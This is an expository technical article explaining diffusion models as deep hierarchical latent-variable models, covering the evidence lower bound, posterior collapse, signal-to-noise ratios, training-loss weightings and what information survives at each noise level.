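# Diffusion models as deep hierarchical latent-variable models: what each noise level represents

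## Latent variables, variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative model, which learns from a collection of images (or sounds, or molecules) to produce new ones that resemble them. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, often over tens or hundreds of steps. The partly noisy images along the way form a chain with the same mathematical form as a hierarchical variational autoencoder, an older kind of model in which each layer of hidden variables generates the layer beneath it. Researchers had hoped that the layers of such a model would be ordered by abstraction, with the subject of a picture near the top and its texture near the bottom. The shared form raises the question of whether a diffusion model's noise levels are also ordered by abstraction or only reflect how much of the picture the noise has destroyed.

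### A small latent-variable model

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed data. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024) begins with the Gaussian mixture, which is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the data are brightness readings from photographs, on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody recorded whether each photograph was taken by day or night. The model first draws the time of day, which is night with probability 0.3 and day with probability 0.7. It then draws a brightness from a bell curve centred on 2 for night or 6 for day, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

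Time of day is the latent variable $z$ and brightness is the observation $x$. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 make up the *prior*, $p(z)$, which is the distribution of $z$ before any reading. The two bell curves are $p(x|z)$. Bayes' rule combines these to give the *posterior*, $p(z|x)$, which is the distribution of $z$ after a reading. A reading of 3 raises the probability of night from 30% to about 96%. A reading of 4 lies halfway between the two centres, so it gives no information about the time of day, and the posterior stays at 0.3 and 0.7.

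The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, puts a number on that difference. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(z) - \log p(z)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is about 1.0 nat (1.4 bits) for the reading of 3 and exactly zero for the reading of 4.

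### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) keeps this structure, but its latent variable is a list of continuous numbers, its prior is a standard Gaussian, and a neural network called the *decoder* supplies $p(x|z)$. These changes make the model more flexible, but the probability of an image becomes an integral over every possible $z$, with no exact solution. Estimating the integral with random draws from the prior also fails, because almost every draw gives the given image a negligible probability (Pauline, Höppe and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces*).

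A second network, the *encoder*, solves this. It takes an image and outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$, an approximation to the true posterior, so that the draws land where they matter. With an encoder in place, the log-likelihood of an image splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Hence its name, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO. The gap between bound and truth is the encoder's error, and it closes only when the encoder matches the true posterior. Nobody can compute that gap directly, but the ELBO itself has a computable form:

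$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction, or how probable the original image is under the decoder, given the code the encoder produced from it. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, this term is, up to a constant, the negative squared pixel error divided by twice that variance. The second term penalizes codes that depart from the prior. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) breaks this penalty down further and shows that, averaged over the data, it is at least as large as the mutual information between image and code. Any information the code carries about the image therefore adds to the penalty and must improve reconstruction enough to offset it.

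### Several layers, and what people hoped for

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables, $z_1$ next to the data up to $z_L$ at the top. Generation starts at the top, and in the simplest version each layer depends only on the one above:

$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(z_L)\, p(z_{L-1}|z_L) \cdots p(z_1|z_2)\, p(x|z_1).$$

The ELBO still has one reconstruction term, but the single KL penalty becomes a sum of penalties, one per layer. Each penalty compares the encoder's distribution for that layer with the distribution predicted from the layer above.

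Hierarchical latent-variable models were attractive because their layers might separate features by level of abstraction, as well as fit the data better. Image classifiers were known to build up features in stages, with edges and simple shapes in the low layers and object detectors in the high ones. A layered generative model might do the same in reverse. *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives an example in which the top layer could represent an object's class and the layer below could represent the parts that objects of that class tend to have. The tutorial *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) uses the analogy of Plato's cave, where people who see only shadows could explain them by solid objects, and then explain the objects by something more abstract still. If a trained model worked this way, a user could read off or change one kind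 of property at a chosen layer without affecting the rest.

The usual obstacle is *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder's distribution for a latent variable equals the prior for every image. The variable's KL penalty is then zero and it carries no information. In a hierarchy, this usually happens to the upper layers. Lai and colleagues explain that the lower layers and the decoder can already reconstruct the image, so little training signal reaches the layers above. In the worst case, which *Disentangling to Cluster* (2019) describes, the bottom of the stack trains as an ordinary single-layer VAE, while each higher layer converges to a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the adjacent layer.

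Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016), in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, observed this in models with one to five latent layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A plain VAE gained nothing from any layer beyond the first, and individual units went inactive early in training and never recovered. With batch normalisation and a warm-up period that phases in the KL penalty, up to three layers became useful. Their larger change was an encoder that runs from the top layer down, as generation does, and at each layer combines evidence from the image with the prediction from above. With this encoder, the Ladder VAE improved with every added layer, and its bound reached −85.23 with five layers, against −87.49 for the best plain VAE (higher is better). On NORB, a set of grey-scale photographs of toys, no model gained from more than three layers, and *BIVA* (2019), which introduced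 a deeper successor, reports that very deep Ladder VAEs still collapse.

Posterior collapse remains a problem. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for it. Collapse begins when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is the variance of the data along its most variable direction. Above that threshold, the decoder can treat all the structure in the data as noise. *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes another correction.

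Keeping every layer active would not be enough to make the layers meaningful. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a perfectly trained hierarchy the bottom layer alone can reproduce the data distribution. Under a mild condition, repeatedly encoding an image to $z_1$ and decoding it eventually produces samples from the true distribution without using $z_2$ or any higher layer. Generating an image in a single pass still requires the upper layers to supply a sensible $z_1$, but the proof means that good training does not guarantee distinct content in those layers. They also argue that the Gaussian distributions linking the layers cannot capture how an object class relates to its parts, because the parts can be arranged in several quite different ways and a single Gaussian has only one peak.

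Their experiment bears this out, in a slightly surprising way. They trained three-layer models on MNIST and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then redrew the randomness in one layer while holding the other two fixed. Almost all the variation in the images came from the top layer, and the lower two produced only small local changes. This is roughly the reverse of the collapse that Sønderby and colleagues saw, and it is no more use to someone looking for classes above and parts below. A later test gives a similar verdict on a stronger model: *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) trains a six-layer BIVA on MNIST and finds the learned hierarchy ineffective. (Both papers go on to propose a replacement, so they had some reason to look for failures.)

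In all these results, the ELBO scores the fit of the whole stack, and the modelling can be divided among the layers in many ways that reach the same score. Pauline and colleagues call this non-identifiability and count it among the reasons hierarchical VAEs never matched the later success of diffusion models.

### The diffusion process

A diffusion model settles the division of labour in advance. Its encoder has nothing to learn, because it is a fixed rule for adding noise. Pauline and colleagues credit the idea to Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in 2015, and they credit Ho, Jain and Abbeel in 2020 with much of the engineering that made it practical. The rule is called the *forward process*, and it turns a clean image $x_0$ into a noisy one in a single line:

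$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e.$$

Here $e$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one, drawn independently for every pixel. The number $a_t$ scales the image down, and $s_t$ sets the amount of noise. The list of pairs $(a_t, s_t)$ is the *noise schedule*. It begins at $a_0 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, a clean image, and ends with $a_T$ close to 0 and $s_T$ close to 1, nearly pure noise. A popular choice keeps $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$, so pixel values have the same overall spread at every level. The noisy images $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the model's latent variables, and each is the same size as the original image.

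A larger $t$ always means more noise here. Generation runs the other way, from $x_T$ down to $x_0$, so the "early steps" of generation are the high-noise ones. Some papers run the clock in the opposite direction, and schedules differ, so step 500 of 1,000 can mean a faint haze in one model and near-total noise in another. The *signal-to-noise ratio* removes the ambiguity:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(t) = a_t^2 / s_t^2.$$

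With $a_t^2 = 0.9$ and $s_t^2 = 0.1$ the SNR is 9. With the two values swapped it is about 0.11.

The model then has to learn only the reverse process. A network called the *denoiser* receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates the clean image. (Many models estimate the noise $e$ instead, which is equivalent because, given $x_t$, the noise determines the clean image and vice versa.) Training minimises the squared error of the estimate. An average minimises expected squared error, so an ideal denoiser outputs the average of all clean images compatible with $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is given $x_t$. This average is the *posterior mean*, $\mathbb{E}[x_0|x_t]$. Lai and colleagues use the same fact about averages to explain why ordinary VAEs produce blurry pictures.

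A one-pixel image shows the effect of averaging. If the pixel is black ($-1$) or white ($+1$) with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of $\tanh(a_t x_t / s_t^2)$. For a noisy value of 0.5, the ideal denoiser outputs 0.9998 at an SNR of 9, so the pixel is almost certainly white. At an SNR of 0.11 it outputs 0.17, a mid-grey that no image in the collection contains. For photographs, the average at high noise is a blur of many candidate pictures. The denoiser's output there summarizes what can still be inferred about the image and is not a rough draft of one particular picture.

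Generation does not jump straight to that average. It takes a small step towards it, asks the denoiser again at the slightly lower noise level, and repeats. Samplers come in two kinds. A *stochastic sampler* moves to a weighted mix of the current noisy image and the estimated clean one, then adds a small dose of fresh noise. A *deterministic sampler*, of which DDIM is the best-known example, adds none. It works out which noise the current estimate implies and recombines the same two ingredients in the proportions of the next level:

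$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + s_{t-1}\,\hat{e}.$$

With an ideal denoiser and small enough steps, deterministic and stochastic samplers give the same distribution of images at every noise level. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise $x_T$ alone fixes every detail of the final image, whereas a stochastic sampler adds randomness at each step, so two runs from the same $x_T$ can produce different images. A claim that some step "decides" the subject of an image is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sampler.

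Large image models often run this whole process on compressed codes, which a separately trained autoencoder produces and later turns back into pixels. This is called *latent diffusion*, where "latent" refers to the compressed code. A noisy latent, by contrast, is any $x_t$ with $t > 0$, whether the process runs on pixels or on codes.

Written out this way, a diffusion model looks like a hierarchical VAE with a fixed encoder and many layers (the exact correspondence takes a short derivation). It is less clear whether its higher layers represent more abstract features, as was hoped of hierarchical VAEs, and two recent textbooks describe them differently. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker hold that the layers of a hierarchical VAE grow more semantically informative towards the top, while the latents of a diffusion model "generally have no semantic meaning" and carry less and less information about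 the image. The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest that this overstates what hierarchical VAEs learn. Lai and colleagues describe diffusion as "refining coarse structures into fine details", which suggests a hierarchy. Both descriptions can be true. Each $x_t$ is only a noisy copy of the image and contains less information about it as $t$ rises, but noise need not remove all features at the same rate. At a given level, the fur may be unrecoverable while the outline of the dog is not. However, an outline is also larger than a hair and usually higher in contrast, so the order in which features disappear could depend on size and contrast rather than meaning.

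## A diffusion model written as a hierarchical autoencoder

Deriving the correspondence requires only the forward process, Bayes' rule and the KL divergence between two Gaussians. *Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) gives the full derivation, and the one here follows it except for the labels. The paper uses $z_0$ for the lowest latent, which is already slightly noisy. Here that latent is $x_1$, and $x_0$ is the clean image.

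### From the chain to the bound

A diffusion model generates from the top down, so its joint distribution is

$$p(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1}|x_t).$$

This is the formula for the simplest hierarchical VAE, with $x_t$ in place of $z_t$. The encoder climbs the same chain and adds noise at each step. Its distribution over all the latents, $q(x_1, \dots, x_T|x_0)$, is therefore the product of the single-step distributions $q(x_t|x_{t-1})$, with one factor for each $t$ from 1 to $T$.

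The step from $t-1$ to $t$ multiplies the image by $r_t = a_t/a_{t-1}$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $v_t = s_t^2 - r_t^2 s_{t-1}^2$. With these values, applying the steps one after another gives $x_t$ the same distribution as computing it directly from $x_0$ with $x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e$.

The ELBO is the average of $\log p(x_0, \dots, x_T) - \log q(x_1, \dots, x_T|x_0)$ over draws from the encoder. In this form it is awkward to use, because the factors of $q$ run upwards and those of $p$ run downwards, and no two of them describe the same variable. Bayes' rule turns the encoder round. Once the clean image is given, the same distribution over the latents also factors from the top:

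$$q(x_1, \dots, x_T|x_0) = q(x_T|x_0)\prod_{t=2}^{T} q(x_{t-1}|x_t, x_0).$$

Now the factors pair off, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_0|x_1)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_T|x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big) - \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)\right].$$

The reconstruction term contributes little if $x_1$ is almost clean. For this term, Kingma and colleagues treat each colour value separately and give each of its 256 possible values a probability proportional to how likely noise would be to turn it into the observed value. The prior term compares the top latent with a standard Gaussian. The noise schedule makes this term close to zero, and the denoiser does not affect it. Nearly everything the model has to learn is therefore in the sum, which has one KL divergence for each step between neighbouring latents.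 Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues trained the original diffusion models on this kind of bound in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), so the link to variational inference was there from the beginning.

### What one level costs

The distribution $q(x_{t-1}|x_t, x_0)$ answers an easy question: given the clean image and a noisy version of it, where was the slightly less noisy version? The answer is a Gaussian with

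$$\text{mean} = \frac{r_t s_{t-1}^2}{s_t^2}\,x_t + \frac{a_{t-1} v_t}{s_t^2}\,x_0, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{v_t s_{t-1}^2}{s_t^2}.$$

During generation there is no clean image to consult. The model therefore uses the same formula with the denoiser's estimate $\hat{x}_0$ in place of $x_0$. The two Gaussians then have equal variances, and the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The $x_t$ parts of the means cancel, which leaves

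$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a_{t-1}^2 v_t}{s_{t-1}^2 s_t^2}\,\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2.$$

Substituting $v_t = s_t^2 - (a_t^2/a_{t-1}^2)\,s_{t-1}^2$ collapses the fraction into a difference of two ratios, each of them an SNR:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{SNR}(t-1) - \mathrm{SNR}(t)\big)\,\|x_0 - \hat{x}_0\|^2.$$

Each level's term in the loss is half the increase in SNR from stepping down from that level, times the denoiser's squared error. For the black-or-white pixel in the previous section, the ideal estimate was 0.17 at an SNR of 0.11 and a noisy value of 0.5. If the pixel was white (+1), the squared error is about 0.68, and a step down to an SNR of 0.25 adds about 0.05 nats to the loss. At an SNR of 9 the estimate was 0.9998, and a step to an SNR of 20 would add only roughly a ten-millionth of a nat. Almost all of this pixel's loss comes from high noise levels,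 because at low noise the noisy value already makes its colour clear.

The formula depends on modelling each step down as a single Gaussian. The true distribution of $x_{t-1}$ given only $x_t$ is a mixture with one component for every image that $x_t$ could have come from, and it may have many peaks. Zhao and colleagues raised this problem as an objection to learned hierarchies, and diffusion models avoid it by taking small steps. When $x_{t-1}$ is only slightly less noisy than $x_t$, the components are much wider than the spacing between them, so the mixture is close to a single Gaussian.

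### Infinitely many levels

Suppose the SNRs of $x_1$ and $x_T$ stay fixed while the number of levels between them grows. Plot the squared error of the denoiser against SNR. The sum of the level costs is half the area of a staircase on this plot, where each step is as wide as one SNR difference and as high as the error at its noisier end. A good denoiser makes smaller errors as the SNR rises, so the staircase lies above the curve, and adding levels brings it down. In the limit the sum becomes an integral:

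$$\mathcal{L}_\infty = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_{\mathrm{SNR_{min}}}^{\mathrm{SNR_{max}}} \|x_0 - \hat{x}_0(x_v, v)\|^2\, dv,$$

where $x_v$ is the noisy latent with an SNR of $v$. For the black-or-white pixel and an ideal denoiser, this integral over all SNRs comes to exactly one bit, which is the right price for a fair coin toss.

Kingma and colleagues measured the benefit of depth on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide. They used bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to store one colour value (8 for raw data). Models trained and tested with 10 levels reached 4.31, those with 100 reached 2.84, and those with 1,000 reached 2.67. The continuous model reached 2.65. Adding levels helps a great deal up to a few hundred, after which more levels mostly reduce the error from using discrete steps.

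The idea of letting the number of layers go to infinity is older than this work. Tzen and Raginsky (2019), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, shrank the steps of deep latent Gaussian models as the number of layers grew. The limit is a stochastic differential equation, a rule for continuous motion with a predictable part (the *drift*) and a random part. Neural networks set both parts, and the experiments used synthetic data. Huang, Lim and Courville (2021), in *A Variational Perspective on Diffusion-Based Generative Models and Score Matching*, credit them with the view that diffusion models are the continuous limit of hierarchical VAEs, and prove it.

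They derive a bound directly for the continuous process. Dividing the generating and encoding processes into $L$ steps gives a hierarchical VAE with $L$ layers, and their theorem shows that its ordinary ELBO converges to the continuous bound as $L$ grows. The theorem covers more than the calculation above because the encoder's drift may also be learned. It requires the drifts, the noise scale and their derivatives up to fourth order to be continuous and bounded, and the noise never to vanish in any direction. The usual forward process does not meet the boundedness condition as stated, because a step that shrinks the image has a drift proportional to the image. Cutting off the drift at pixel values that never occur in practice would presumably fix this. The fixed Gaussian encoder does not need the theorem, since its integral follows directly from the sum.

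### Why the schedule drops out

The continuous bound is the area under a curve whose horizontal axis is SNR, so it contains no $t$. A schedule only assigns an SNR to each value of $t$, so two schedules with the same lowest and highest SNR give the same bound. Kingma and colleagues also prove that the latents of any two schedules are identical at equal SNR apart from their scale, since dividing $x_t$ by $a_t$ gives $x_0 + e/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$. A denoiser for one schedule can therefore serve the other after rescaling its input, and the two models then generate the same distribution of images.

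The endpoints do matter, and the lower end of the noise range can matter a lot. Ho, Jain and Abbeel's schedule stops at an SNR of about $e^8$, or 3,000. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, the lowest latent then still has noise with a standard deviation of more than two grey levels. A reconstruction term that treats every colour value separately pays about 3.3 bits per value to resolve that, before any other level has cost anything. Kingma and colleagues found that models held to this schedule stayed above 4 bits per dimension. When they let training choose the endpoints, the highest SNR rose to about $e^{13.3}$, where the noise is around a sixth of a grey level. (They also fed the network extra periodic functions of each pixel value, without which it made poor use of such clean latents.)

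Between its endpoints, the schedule still affects training, because training estimates the integral from randomly sampled noise levels, and a poorly chosen schedule makes those estimates vary widely. With identical endpoints and an identical bound of 2.66, the variance of the estimate was 0.53 for a schedule fitted to minimise it and above 31 for two standard schedules. The placement of steps also matters when a sampler takes only a few. But a level's number has no meaning of its own, so any hierarchy of meaning among noise levels must come from the SNR and the images.

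### Differences from a learned hierarchy

Huang and colleagues describe the fixed encoder as freezing the inference path. Training therefore cannot move information between levels the way it can in a learned hierarchy, because noise alone determines how much of the image reaches each level. Even when Kingma and colleagues trained the noise schedule along with the denoiser, the encoder learned only how much noise to add, not what to keep. Some models, including DiffEnc, give the encoder more to learn. *Diffusion Models as an Extension of Variational Autoencoders*, a 2025 conference abstract, covers a related family in which both directions of the chain are trainable.

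Each latent is also as large as the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a chain with 1,000 levels has about three million latent values per image. Learned hierarchies often have small upper layers that can hold only a summary of the image. In a diffusion model, the top levels are as large as the bottom ones, and only noise stops them from holding fine detail.

A diffusion model uses one network for every level, with the noise level as an extra input, while a learned hierarchy usually gives each layer its own parameters. Together with the fixed encoder, this sharing makes very deep hierarchies practical. To train level 700, a program noises the image directly to that level, runs the denoiser once and scales up the loss, without computing the other levels. A training step therefore takes the same amount of computation with ten levels as with ten thousand, whereas a learned hierarchy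 must run all its layers to evaluate its bound. However, because the levels share the capacity of a single network, improving it at one noise level can make it worse at another.

Finally, the chain is Markov, so each latent depends on the rest of the chain only through its neighbours. Strong learned hierarchies commonly let each layer depend directly on all the layers above it. In a diffusion model, the last step takes only $x_1$ as input, so information from the top levels must pass through every level below to reach the data.

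### Each noisy latent is a running total

That last property changes what it can mean for a level to "represent" something. In a learned hierarchy, each layer can hold a separate variable that can be examined on its own. In a diffusion model, the latent $x_t$ is cumulative and contains whatever has emerged at its own level and at all the levels above. Finding what one level adds therefore requires comparing its latent with the one at the level above.

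For Gaussian noise the subtraction has an exact form. Write $u_t = x_t/a_t$ for the rescaled latent, which is the clean image plus noise of variance $1/\mathrm{SNR}(t)$, and let $\Delta$ be the SNR gained by one step down. Then

$$u_{t-1} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}(t)\,u_t + \Delta\,y_t}{\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)}, \qquad y_t = x_0 + \text{fresh noise of variance } 1/\Delta.$$

The noise in $y_t$ is independent of the noise in $u_t$. Going from an SNR of 5 to 9 is therefore the same as keeping the old observation and averaging it with a new, independent observation of SNR 4. Each level contributes one such observation, $y_t$. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ has a simple form because the encoder and the model both draw $y_t$ from Gaussians of variance $1/\Delta$. The encoder's Gaussian is centred on the true image $x_0$ and the model's on its estimate $\hat{x}_0$, so the KL divergence between them is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\|x_0-\hat{x}_0\|^2$.

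Every $y_t$ measures the whole image in the same way, with noise that affects all pixels equally. No level measures subject matter or texture separately. If the levels differ in which features they determine, the difference must come from the images, where some features can be recognised from less evidence than others.

The *data-processing inequality* makes the order of the levels precise. It states that if $x_t$ comes from $x_{t-1}$ by a process that does not consult the image again, then $x_t$ cannot contain more information about the image than $x_{t-1}$ does:

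$$I(x_0; x_t) \le I(x_0; x_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The Markov property gives a stronger statement. Once $x_{t-1}$ is available, $x_t$ adds nothing about the image or about any property of it, be it the class, the pose or the colour of one pixel. A high-noise latent therefore has no knowledge of the subject that a low-noise latent lacks, and "the subject is in the high levels" cannot be true of the latents themselves. The defensible version concerns the increments: the subject may become recoverable at high noise, so that later observations have little to add about it. The redundancy of upper layers that Zhao and colleagues proved for learned hierarchies is in plain view here, since $x_1$ is very nearly the image.

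The inequality has two limits. It concerns the information an ideal observer could extract, so a particular classifier may still do better on a noisier input that suits it. It also applies only to latents made by adding noise to an image. With a deterministic sampler, where $x_T$ alone fixes the image, every latent along the path determines all the others.

### Posterior collapse and generalisation

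*Diffusion as Infinite HVAEs*, a poster at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, concludes from the correspondence that the fixed encoder lets diffusion models avoid the posterior collapse of deep VAEs. It also concludes that this structure is the key to diffusion models' superior generalisation to images outside the training set.

The claim about collapse follows from the definitions. The encoder of a diffusion model centres $x_t$ on $a_t x_0$, so its distribution differs between images whenever $a_t$ is above zero, and training cannot change that. The denoiser can reduce a level's KL penalty only by estimating the image better. Each level also has its own regression problem, so the upper levels receive a training signal however well the lower ones reconstruct the image. The top level is an exception by design, because the schedule brings $x_T$ so close to a standard Gaussian that it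 very nearly satisfies the definition of collapse. A level can also be active without being meaningful, as the three-layer models of Zhao and colleagues showed.

The mathematics does not guarantee that a diffusion model generalises. If the training set is treated as the entire data distribution, the ideal denoiser outputs a weighted average of training images, and a sampler that follows it exactly ends on one of them. This model has the same fixed encoder and the best possible training loss, but it only reproduces training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that full memorisation and generalisation are incompatible in diffusion models, unlike in supervised learning, where a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models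 Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, had earlier reported the same dichotomy from experiments. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to identify what stops real networks from reaching the optimum.

Why diffusion models generalise is still disputed. Marion and Wu list limited network capacity and the implicit regularisation of the optimiser among the proposed explanations. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, compared trained networks with the ideal denoiser for the training set and found a local bias common to several architectures. They suggest that networks generalise because they denoise each region mainly from its surroundings. Kingma and colleagues offer slight support for this: their models were more likely to overfit when they added attention blocks, which let distant parts of the image influence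 each other. The encoder was the same with and without those blocks, so it can't fully explain why the models generalise.

Even the premise is less certain than it looks. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the diffusion model of Kingma and colleagues reached 2.65 bits per dimension on test images, while two strong hierarchical VAEs, the Very Deep VAE and NVAE, reached 2.87 and 2.91. With extensive augmentation, such as flips and rotations, the diffusion model reached 2.49 and the best hierarchical VAE in their comparison reached 2.51. These models also differ in architecture, so the figures do not isolate the encoder's effect. A fair test would use the same denoising network, data and loss in two versions, make the encoder learnable in only one, and compare the gaps between training and test bounds. *Diffusion as Infinite HVAEs* cites invariance to the schedule in support of its view,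 but this cannot replace such a test because the invariance holds just as well for a model that memorises. Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025) take a more promising theoretical approach in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*. They derive guarantees for both kinds of model within one framework that treats encoder and generator separately, which could in principle show how much each contributes.

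### Training reweights the levels

Most diffusion models do not train on the ELBO. Ho, Jain and Abbeel obtained better pictures by asking the network for the noise $e$, drawing $t$ uniformly and minimising the plain squared error. To compare this with the bound, let $\lambda$ be the logarithm of the SNR. The squared error in the noise equals the SNR times the squared error in the image, so the bound is also an integral over $\lambda$ in which every doubling of the SNR counts equally. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that all the common training losses have the form

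$$\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}} w(\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2\, d\lambda,$$

and differ only in the weight $w$. The ELBO has $w = 1$ throughout. For any chosen weight, the loss is again independent of the schedule between its endpoints. In the plain squared-error recipe, however, nobody chooses the weight separately. Drawing $t$ uniformly makes the weight proportional to the time the schedule spends near each SNR, so there a change of schedule is a change of loss.

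The table gives relative weights calculated from the formulas of Kingma and Gao, scaled so that each loss has weight 1 at an SNR of 1. In *v-prediction* the network estimates a particular mixture of noise and image, and in *flow matching* it estimates the difference between them. These two losses have identical weights with the schedules used here. *Min-SNR* is a noise-prediction loss with an extra reduction in weight at low noise.

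| Loss | SNR 0.01 (high noise) | SNR 1 | SNR 100 (low noise) | Weight never falls as noise rises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Noise prediction, cosine schedule | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | no |
| Min-SNR, cosine schedule | 0.20 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| v-prediction (cosine schedule) and flow matching | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | yes |
| Kingma and Gao's sigmoid weight | 1.13 | 1 | 0.08 | yes |

The last column matters because Kingma and Gao prove that if the weight never falls as noise rises, the loss is still an ELBO for images with Gaussian noise added. A three-level chain shows why. Its loss terms are A at the top, B in the middle and C at the bottom, with weights 3, 2 and 1. The loss 3A + 2B + C is the sum of A, A + B and A + B + C, each of which is the bound for a complete hierarchy, up to a constant. The last hierarchy models nearly clean images, and the other two stop further up and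 treat a noisier version of the image as their data. Weights of 1, 3 and 1 do not split up this way, because the top-only bound, A, would have to be subtracted twice.

With continuous levels, the same bookkeeping is an integration by parts. Let $\mathcal{L}(t)$ be the total cost from level $t$ upwards, which is, up to a constant, the negative ELBO of an image noised to level $t$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \int \frac{dw}{dt}\,\mathcal{L}(t)\,dt + w(\lambda_{\max})\,\mathcal{L}(\text{lowest level}) + \text{constant}.$$

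If $w$ never falls with $t$, the coefficients are all non-negative and can be scaled to form a probability distribution over noise levels. Training on the weighted loss is then equivalent to drawing a level from this distribution, noising the image to that level and maximising the ELBO of the noised image. The weighted loss can therefore be seen as a mixture of hierarchies with different depths, which all share the levels near the top but only rarely extend down to almost clean images.

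The theorem's condition is sufficient for an ELBO interpretation but doesn't guarantee good samples. On ImageNet photographs 64 pixels wide, Kingma and Gao replaced the noise-prediction weight with a sigmoid curve that satisfies the condition. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), improved from 1.85 to 1.68. Shifting the curve too far towards low noise made FID worse than the baseline, at 1.94, although the shifted curve also satisfies the condition. EDM, a widely used recipe whose weight violates the condition, scored 1.43, as did a version they modified to satisfy it. The shape of the weight evidently matters more than whether it has an ELBO interpretation.

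Kingma and Gao recall an observation about older models that suggests why neglecting low noise might help. Training on images reduced from 8 bits per colour value to 5 often gives better-looking samples, probably because the last bits are hard to model and nearly invisible. In *Variational Diffusion Models*, the CIFAR-10 model tuned for likelihood had an FID of 7.41, and switching to the weighting of Ho, Jain and Abbeel lowered it to 4.0. Kingma and colleagues hypothesize that gains of this kind come from a greater emphasis on global consistency and coarse patterns, but FID alone cannot confirm this.

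An unlimited network would learn the same function under any positive weighting, since the posterior mean is the best answer at every noise level. Real networks have limited capacity, so they lose accuracy at levels with low weight. A network trained with any of these losses still defines the same chain, and we can compute its ELBO afterwards, but its accuracy at a given noise level depends partly on that level's weight in training. The weighting therefore also affects the results of experiments that probe what a trained model does at each level.

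## What information survives at each noise level

The mutual information $I(x_0; x_t)$ measures how far a noisy latent narrows down the image it came from:

$$I(x_0; x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_0|x_t) - \log p(x_0)\right].$$

The mutual information between $x_t$ and the original image is zero when $x_t$ is pure noise. For images stored with discrete colour values, it rises to the full information content of the image as the noise vanishes. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that it cannot decrease as the noise level falls. The images determine how fast it rises and which features it concerns.

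### Information and denoising error

Write $\gamma$ for the SNR. The growth of the information depends only on the error of an ideal denoiser:

$$\frac{d}{d\gamma} I(x_0; x_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mmse}(\gamma), \qquad \mathrm{mmse}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|x_0 - \mathbb{E}[x_0|x_t]\big\|^2.$$

MMSE stands for minimum mean square error, and the formula is called the *I-MMSE relation*. It requires Gaussian noise, but the data can have any distribution with finite variance. Guo and colleagues published the relation in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* (2005). *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023) rebuilt the theory of diffusion models on it.

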